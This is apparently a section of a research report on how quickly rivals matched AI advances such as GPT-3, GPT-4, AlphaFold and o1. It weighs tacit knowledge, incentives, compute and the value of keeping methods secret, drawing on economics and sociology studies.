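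A rival can reproduce an advance faster if it can test the parts separately. If the advance has 20 parts and the rival has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, it should expect to get about two wrong. If it can test each part alone, it can find those two and fix them. If it can test only the finished system and must start again after each failure, it will need about eight attempts on average.

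In *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, Rivkin (2000) built a formal model of companies in which the value of each choice depends on the company's other choices. He left out other barriers, such as secrecy or lack of money, and found that copying could still fail. When many choices interact, no practical method is guaranteed to find the best combination. Companies that improve one choice at a time get stuck on a mediocre combination, and those that try to copy the leader's whole strategy lose a lot from small mistakes.

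Suppose an old network design with old training data scores 50, and a new design with new data scores 80, but changing only the design or only the data lowers the score to 40. A rival that tries one change at a time will see the score fall, undo the change and stay at 50. Even if it knows both of the leader's ideas, it could conclude that neither one helps.

AlphaFold 2 partly fits Rivkin's model. Other groups had found several of its ideas, but nobody had combined them. But some of its parts had overlapping functions, so leaving one out often made little difference. David Baker's laboratory came close to its accuracy in under eight months using five ideas from a talk. If small mistakes had been as damaging as they are in the model, this partial copy should have performed much worse.

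AlphaFold 3 was also a complicated system, yet Chai Discovery reported similar accuracy after only four months. DeepMind had described the system in detail, and OpenFold had already provided working code for many of the parts, so rivals didn't have to search for the right combination. The code helped because a program can be copied exactly, while a company imitating another's organisation has to rebuild it from observation.

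Rivkin (2001), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, adds that a leader gains most from a moderately complex strategy, which rivals can't copy but the leader can repeat. Rivals can easily copy a simple strategy, and even the leader can't repeat an extremely intricate one in a new place. Waymo's growth looks like an example of moderate complexity, since it opened in new cities at an increasing pace while most of its competitors remained small.

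### Skills that people learn from each other

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is the classic study of tacit knowledge. Harry Collins, a British sociologist, followed the spread of the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser, from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it. The laboratory had a working laser in early 1968, kept it secret for two years and then published papers about it. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

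Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Even after a visit, they often had to go back or call again when their own laser failed.

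The people who knew how to build the laser could not fully explain it. One told Collins he had four theories of how it worked, which contradicted each other. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly into shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both groups' lasers worked.

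In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained why people who built the laser from a circuit diagram could not get it to fire. They put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long. Visitors to a working laboratory saw the capacitor raised close to the electrode on a metal frame, and they built theirs the same way.

Some of the secrecy was deliberate. Scientists rarely refused a visit, but they might answer only the questions visitors thought to ask. One said he told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

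Machine learning methods seem easier to reproduce from written descriptions. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes Edward Raff's attempts to rebuild the methods in 255 papers without looking at the original code. He counted an attempt as successful if his own program confirmed at least three-quarters of a paper's claims, with some allowance for small differences. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5 percent.

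Contact with the authors still made a large difference. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that attempts succeeded 85 percent of the time when authors helped and 4 percent when they did not reply. It adds that authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to answer, so the help itself may explain only part of the gap. The papers Raff tried to reproduce all date from before 2018, and reproducing a method alone is a much smaller task than training a model like GPT-4 at a company.

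GPT-3 fits Collins's account. OpenAI had published most of the settings, but Meta's engineers still had to learn by experience how to rescue a failing run. Several companies that caught up with GPT-4 were founded by people who had trained large models elsewhere, or had hired such people. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample, because Facebook rebuilt it from DeepMind's papers and found the missing settings by trying a few values.

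Some leads may last longer because each attempt to match them costs more. An undocumented setting is a minor problem if a team can test five values in a few days, but a serious one if every full-scale test costs millions of dollars. Undocumented skill should therefore protect leads that depend on very large training runs more than those that depend on small ones.

Collins also found an exception to his pattern. A British government laboratory and a French one built an improved version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians. Groups that already had the relevant skills could reach a similar result at about the same time, as AI companies often do now.

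### Motive and release

Lack of incentive explains the long leads of game-playing systems better than it explains the others. OpenAI Five is the clearest example, since other groups had little to gain from matching it and none is known to have tried. Lack of incentive does not explain the leads of GPT-4 and Waymo's taxis, because companies had billions of dollars to gain from matching them and still took a year or more.

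Releasing a system can remove the reason to match it, as it did for most of AlphaFold 2's rivals. Baidu and the OpenFold team are partial exceptions, because they rebuilt the program even though anyone could already use it. When a developer sells access instead, rivals still have a reason to match the system, because they have to build their own to share in the profits.

### How much 18 cases can show

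With only 18 cases, we can't measure how much each factor matters. Even if every factor were just yes or no, the five in the table could combine in 32 ways. The factors also tend to occur together. Most of the shortest leads belong to recent language models, and nearly all of these have undisclosed methods, paid access, a strong commercial motive and several rivals already at work. Any one of these factors could appear to cause the short leads when another was responsible.

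This report also includes these cases because they are famous. Long leads and surprisingly quick matches attract attention, but few people remember an ordinary advance that a competitor matched after five months. Mansfield's team avoided much of this selection bias by choosing products more or less at random from those the companies they studied had recently introduced, but nobody has done the same for AI.

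Comparing two advances by the same developer in the same field is more informative because less changes between them. AlphaGo Zero's lead was shorter than AlphaGo Lee's, and AlphaFold 3's was probably shorter than AlphaFold 2's, though the range of estimates for AlphaFold 3 is too wide to be sure. DeepMind described its method in detail all four times, but by the second advance in each field, its rivals had the software and experience to match it. These two pairs are the best evidence that rivals' preparation shortens leads.

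By contrast, OpenAI's lead in language models grew from seven months with GPT-3 to a year with GPT-4. Rivals were better prepared for GPT-4, but it needed about 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, and OpenAI no longer published its method. We can't tell from this comparison whether the extra compute or the secrecy mattered more.

### Why leads among language models have shortened

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the three longest leads after GPT-4's all began in 2024 and lasted 84 to 98 days, according to Epoch AI. The longest lead that began in 2025 was GPT-5's, at 61 days. GPT-5.5 Pro, which took first place in April 2026, may have reversed the trend toward shorter leads.

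One likely reason leads have become shorter is that more companies can afford to compete. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists six developers founded between 2021 and 2023: Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Moonshot. In the first half of 2026, nine developers had models that scored between 149 and 161 on Epoch AI's index. At the usual rate of progress, the ninth was less than eleven months behind the first. At the top of the ranking, GPT-4 led Anthropic's best model by about seven points in July 2023, while GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points in June 2026.

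Established companies, not the newest ones, ended these leads. By Epoch AI's scores, every model that set a record between August 2025 and April 2026 came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, all of which were already competing when GPT-4 appeared. New companies may have pushed them to release models sooner, but it probably mattered more that Google and Anthropic put far more money into matching OpenAI.

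Even two strong rivals can make leads short. Suppose each releases a record-breaking model every six months, on dates unrelated to the other's. The leader would keep first place for two months on average before one of them overtook it. With five such rivals, the average would be one month.

Access to similar hardware probably helped rivals catch up, though the evidence is thinner because few developers disclose what they use. Epoch AI's speculative estimates suggest that xAI used over seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 in 2025 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. If those estimates are roughly right, xAI, founded in 2023, needed only about two years to overcome the compute shortage that had held back most of GPT-4's rivals. Grok 4 still scored three points below GPT-5, so compute alone was not enough to match it.

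Mertens and colleagues give compute a larger role, attributing 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to it. If so, rivals with similar machines should end up with similar models. But the best model in their data from before October 2023 was Meta's Llama 2, which was far behind GPT-4, so the data evidently leave GPT-4 out. Their result is therefore better evidence of how language models improved in general than of why GPT-4 stayed ahead.

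Developers also share more of what they know. Mertens and colleagues estimate that by late 2024, improvements common to the whole field had cut the compute needed for a given score to between a seventh and an eighth of its early-2023 level. The effect on followers can be even larger. DeepSeek's V4 almost equalled GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index eight and a half months after GPT-5's release, with about a seventh of the estimated training compute. V4 also used less than half as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 24 points higher. Some of the saving may come from training on other models' answers or tuning for public tests, but a follower with good methods no longer needs to match the leader's training compute.

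The steps between leading models have also become smaller, so a rival can pass the leader with a routine update. GPT-4 scored 86 percent on a broad test of knowledge, while the best earlier result from another developer was 75 percent, even counting models tuned for such tests. By contrast, the record on Epoch AI's index rose by about eleven points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, in six steps that averaged less than two points each.

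Smaller improvements shorten a single model's lead more than a company's, because a company's own updates replace its earlier models. OpenAI, for example, held first place for 216 days in 2025 with four models.

Leads could lengthen again if developers stop sharing improvements. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how cheaper AI systems catch up with the most expensive ones, and it assumes that better hardware and methods benefit everyone. It acknowledges that leading companies might keep their data and techniques to themselves, which could slow followers substantially. In its model, followers still catch up eventually as long as the field makes some shared progress.

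## Whether long leads show that keeping methods secret works

OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, and nobody clearly matched the model for a year. It is tempting to conclude that secrecy protected the lead and would protect others. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Some public advances stayed unmatched for a year or more.
2. Therefore rivals do not quickly find everything they need to match an advance.
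3. Therefore a company that withholds its methods will stay ahead for longer.

The first statement is true, and the second follows from it wherever capable rivals were trying. The third doesn't follow, because a rival needs computing power, data, experienced staff and a reason to spend the money, as well as the method. Withholding the method prolongs a lead only if the rival has everything else, or will have it before working out the method itself.

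Rivals took at least six months to match AlphaGo Zero and 32 months to match DeepNash, even though DeepMind published its methods for both. Secrecy can't explain these delays. The rivals lacked computing power, interest or a better idea of their own.

Some developers also lost leads quickly while keeping their methods secret, as OpenAI did with o1-preview and Anthropic with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This doesn't prove that secrecy is useless. Companies have most reason to hide their methods when rivals are close behind, so we would expect many short leads among secretive companies even if secrecy lengthened them.

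### If a rival had received the full method

Suppose that on the day of an announcement, a capable rival received the leader's complete written method, including the design, settings, code and instructions for preparing the data. It would get no trained model, machines or staff. The question is how much sooner it would have matched the advance:

time gained by secrecy = lead with the method withheld − lead with the method published

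For any one advance, we can't observe both how long the lead lasts with the method secret and how long it lasts with the method published. But we can often limit how much time secrecy added, since it can't be more than the whole lead. DeepSeek passed several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months. Withholding the method delayed DeepSeek by less than that, because it would have needed time to train a model even with full instructions. If a developer publishes its method after a delay, this probably extends the lead by no more than the length of the delay.

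| Advance and follower | What the developer withheld | Time to match | Likely time saved by having the full method at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, Meta | Training code | 23 months | About two weeks |
| AlphaGo Zero, Facebook | Code and a few settings | 6–16 months | Probably weeks |
| AlphaFold 2, Baidu | Most of the method, for 7.5 months | 19 months | Up to about 7.5 months |
| GPT-4, Anthropic | Almost everything | 12 months | Unknown, but less than 12 months |
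| o1-preview, DeepSeek | Almost everything | 4 months | Unknown, but less than 4 months |

The AlphaFold 2 figure assumes that Baidu would have worked at the same pace with an earlier start. Baidu matched AlphaFold 2 a year after DeepMind published the method, so if DeepMind had published it at the CASP14 conference, Baidu would have finished around the end of 2021. But Baidu could use DeepMind's program while it worked, so it had little reason to hurry. A company without access to that program might have needed less than a year, and secrecy would then account for a larger share of the lead.

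### What publishing GPT-3 changed

OpenAI published GPT-3's design and most of its settings but did not release the training code. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had released the code as well, Meta would have finished its replication about two weeks sooner, with a 90 percent range of one to six weeks. By the same estimate, EleutherAI, whose contributors mostly worked part-time, would have finished a smaller model called GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner, with a range of one to six months.

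Saving two weeks is noticeable for Meta, whose project log covers about 11 weeks, but it is only about 2 percent of the 23 months between GPT-3 and Meta's replication. Saving even two months would not have let EleutherAI match GPT-3, because it never had enough GPUs to train a model of that size.

The settings that OpenAI did publish also saved other teams some work. Teams normally find good settings by running many smaller experiments. Starting from GPT-3's values saved anyone rebuilding the model about 8 percent of the computing cost, or some $440,000. EleutherAI could not afford its own search, so it based its settings on GPT-3's, which shortened its project by perhaps two weeks.

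Google and DeepMind already had the engineers and machines, so knowing the result mattered more to them than knowing the method. Rethink Priorities estimates that the release of GPT-3 sped up the two companies' work on large language models by six months, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. It gives the same figure for how long another group would have taken to find the result if OpenAI had published nothing.

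These two estimates lead to different conclusions about how much of its lead OpenAI gave up by publishing. DeepMind finished a better model seven months after GPT-3's publication. If another group would have reached GPT-3's level in six months anyway, publishing barely shortened OpenAI's lead. But if publishing saved DeepMind six months, keeping GPT-3 secret would have extended the lead from seven months to 13. The growth of training compute before 2020 gives some support to the longer figure, since on that trend a model as large as GPT-3 would have been expected about 11 months later than it appeared.

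### The leak of GPT-4's design

Something close to the thought experiment happened with GPT-4. On 10 July 2023, almost four months after its release, Patel and Wong, two analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, described how OpenAI had built it. Their article, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), was written for paying subscribers, but the details soon spread on Twitter.

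According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-3. It was a "mixture of experts", in which much of the network consisted of 16 parts with about 111 billion parameters each, and the model used only two of them at a time. This design allows a model to be very large without a proportional increase in the computing needed for each word.

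Patel and Wong argued that OpenAI was hiding GPT-4's design because rivals could replicate it. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic, Inflection and several other companies to have equally good models "in the near term". Patel also told Semafor that he expected open-source models to surpass GPT-4 eventually.

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus almost eight months after GPT-4's design leaked, and a year after the leak, Meta released an open-weight model that scored higher than GPT-4. Knowing the main features of the design was evidently not enough for a quick match. The leak could still have helped, because even with DeepMind's published method, Facebook took between six and 16 months to match AlphaGo Zero. But Google was already training its own competitor before the leak, and others may have been too. An outside description also lacks the code and many of the settings that a full method would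 include, and OpenAI never confirmed that this one was accurate.

### Shelf life

A secret is worth guarding only while it gives its owner an advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this period an insight's shelf life. It ends when a better technique replaces the insight or somebody else discovers it. They say some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years.

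An insight that stays useful for a long time can be more valuable than a trained model. A thief can use a stolen model at once, but newer models soon surpass it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made language models much better assistants. Someone who had obtained it before publication would have had no finished product, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

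How much security can extend a lead depends heavily on the chance of independent discovery. Suppose that each month an insight has a 5 percent chance of becoming obsolete, a 10 percent chance of being discovered by a rival and a 10 percent chance of leaking. If these are treated as constant rates, the owner's advantage lasts an average of 1/(0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10), or four months. Perfect security would eliminate leaks and extend the average to 6.7 months. If the chance of discovery were only 1 percent a month, the same security would extend the average from about six months to nearly 17.

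| Monthly chance that a rival discovers the insight | Average advantage with leaks | Average advantage without leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 months | 6.7 months |
| 1% | 6.3 months | 16.7 months |

The rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But some evidence suggests that leading companies quickly learn each other's most useful ideas. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe the best balance between a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them. They may have found the laws independently or heard about them from colleagues elsewhere. Either way, DeepMind's silence before publication had not kept the idea from these two competitors.

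Training models to reason step by step may have been a better-kept secret. Buck has heard that OpenAI was secretive about it, even though OpenAI wrongly assumed that other companies already knew. If so, even the company that developed a method can misjudge how long it will stay secret.

Some insights also become easier to discover once a product is on sale. A trick that makes training more stable may leave no trace in the finished model, but anyone who used o1-preview could see that it spent time reasoning before it answered. Rivals could then look for ways to train their own models to do the same.

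Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should protect. They say the decision should depend partly on how likely others are to discover the insight independently and how much harm it could enable. Some insights may do more good if everyone has them.

### How much secret methods are worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that America's leading laboratories would soon have secrets as valuable to a rival as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. His estimate rests on better methods cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of √10 (about 3.2) each year. At that rate, a rival whose methods are *t* years behind needs 10^(*t*/2) times as much compute as the leader to get the same result.

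| How far behind the rival's methods are | Compute needed compared with the leader |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 4 years | 100 times |

The secrets would be worth as much as Aschenbrenner claimed only if a rival's methods were two to four years behind. He thought this was likely because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing. Until about 2022, he wrote, everyone could read about the main techniques, so the quality of a company's models depended mostly on how much money it had raised. He expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead of the rest within a couple of years, unless their secrets leaked. For comparison, he estimated that American restrictions on chip sales perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, a disadvantage equal to about one year's improvement in methods.

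The gap Aschenbrenner predicted has not appeared in the public record. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months rather than years, even on private tests. DeepSeek's V4 almost equalled GPT-5 with far less compute, which would be very surprising if DeepSeek's methods were two years out of date. But companies may have kept their best models to themselves, and Aschenbrenner's forecast allowed for leaks, so the small public gap doesn't show whether well-guarded secrets would have been valuable.

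Buck's post takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce", since open-weight models are fairly close behind despite having less compute and worse data. But it adds that developers of open models probably trained them partly on other models' answers. A follower can thus copy some of a leader's abilities without learning its methods, so a small gap in scores can hide a larger gap in knowledge.

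Buck also guesses that joining a leading AI company would be as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median estimate from company staff who answered the same question was similar. But the question was about information that helps make AI safe, and Buck already hears a lot from friends inside the companies. A competing engineer might learn far more from training-run details, which Buck considers the least important part of what insiders know.

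Mertens and colleagues tried to measure company-specific advantages directly. A model's developer explained between 14 and 34 percent of the differences in scores among the language models they studied, depending on which models they included. DeepSeek got about 2.3 times as much performance per unit of compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. These advantages mattered most for small, cheap models. For the highest-scoring models, the amount of compute mattered much more than company-specific advantages.

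This is a reason to doubt that secret methods alone can keep a company ahead. However, the company effect includes good data and skilled engineers as well as secret techniques, so it could overstate the value of secrets. It could also understate their value, because the calculation treats each company's advantage as constant from 2022 to 2025, and a breakthrough that put a company ahead for six months would mostly not show up.

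### Keeping a secret

Even a very valuable secret can't protect a lead if it leaks. In *Security Forecast*, part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) argues that methods are much harder to guard than trained models. To steal a trained model, a thief has to move terabytes of data unnoticed, while a month's most important ideas might fit in ten kilobytes, a few pages of text. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading company had broad access to such ideas and could probably reproduce them from memory, so a rival might only need to hire one of them. A $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might also work. Dean forecasts how well companies will protect their secrets, but doesn't estimate how much compute or time the secrets are worth.

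Aschenbrenner agreed that security was poor but thought companies could fix it. He argued that only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, so a company could vet and monitor them. He pointed to trading firms that use mathematical models. People at these firms had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms manage to keep their secrets.

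Trading firms have an important advantage over AI companies, though, because they don't sell their strategies to the public or announce how well each one works. An AI company that sells access to a model shows competitors what is possible and lets them collect the model's answers. In January 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Fortune (2025). He gave no details, and DeepSeek later denied training on them deliberately. Keeping training methods secret doesn't stop competitors from training on a model's outputs, and Sacks expected American companies to try to block the practice.

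A leak also helps some rivals far more than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it, although a thief could sell it to such a group. The rivals with the most to gain from a leak are therefore often the most likely to discover the method themselves. Secrecy is most useful against a rival that has plenty of money and computing power but hasn't thought of the method.

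Secrecy may not be worthwhile for companies that are behind. Dean expected Chinese companies to keep sharing their methods until they came close to the American leaders, because until then they would gain more from each other's work than they gave away.

### Hiding the result instead

Announcing what a method can do shows rivals that the goal is reachable, even if the method stays secret. According to Rethink Priorities, publicity about GPT-3's capabilities sped up the developers who followed more than anything else did.

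GPT-3's publicity came mainly from demonstrations of the model rather than from the paper. OpenAI published the paper, which described the method and the test scores, in May 2020 without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. For about six weeks, few people searched the web for GPT-3. Searches rose sharply in mid-July, when people with access to the model began posting examples of what it could do, including writing working computer code.

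Developers have sometimes kept a result secret for longer than their lead lasted after they announced it. By Buck's count, OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months, from November 2023, when an early version called Q* existed, to September 2024. DeepSeek matched o1-preview on several tests 4.3 months later. If DeepSeek had known in November 2023 what the technique could do, it might have started sooner. But OpenAI was still developing the model for much of those ten months, so secrecy did not add the full ten months to its lead.

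Rethink Priorities thinks OpenAI's four-month delay in publishing GPT-3 and DeepMind's nine-month delay with Gopher probably slowed other developers significantly, but it doesn't estimate by how much. DeepMind's delay concealed details about training very large models as well as the result, so any slowdown it caused can't be attributed to hiding the result alone.

The main disadvantage of keeping a model secret is that the company can't sell it, and a competitor may release something similar first. Buck thinks competition has made companies release new models soon after finishing them. That could change if one company gets far enough ahead, especially if it can use its best model to speed up its own research without selling it.

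Failed experiments are easier to hide, and secrecy about them can also delay a rival. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and he reluctantly agreed. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. The German project turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner says ultimately doomed it. He may overstate the effect of one measurement, but publishing Fermi's result could have exposed Bothe's mistake even if Fermi had said little about his method.

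AI companies have similar knowledge about which approaches disappoint. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that scaling up one kind of reinforcement learning for AI agents would not by itself make them dramatically more capable. A competitor without that information could spend months and a lot of compute finding out, while OpenAI would lose no sales by keeping it secret.
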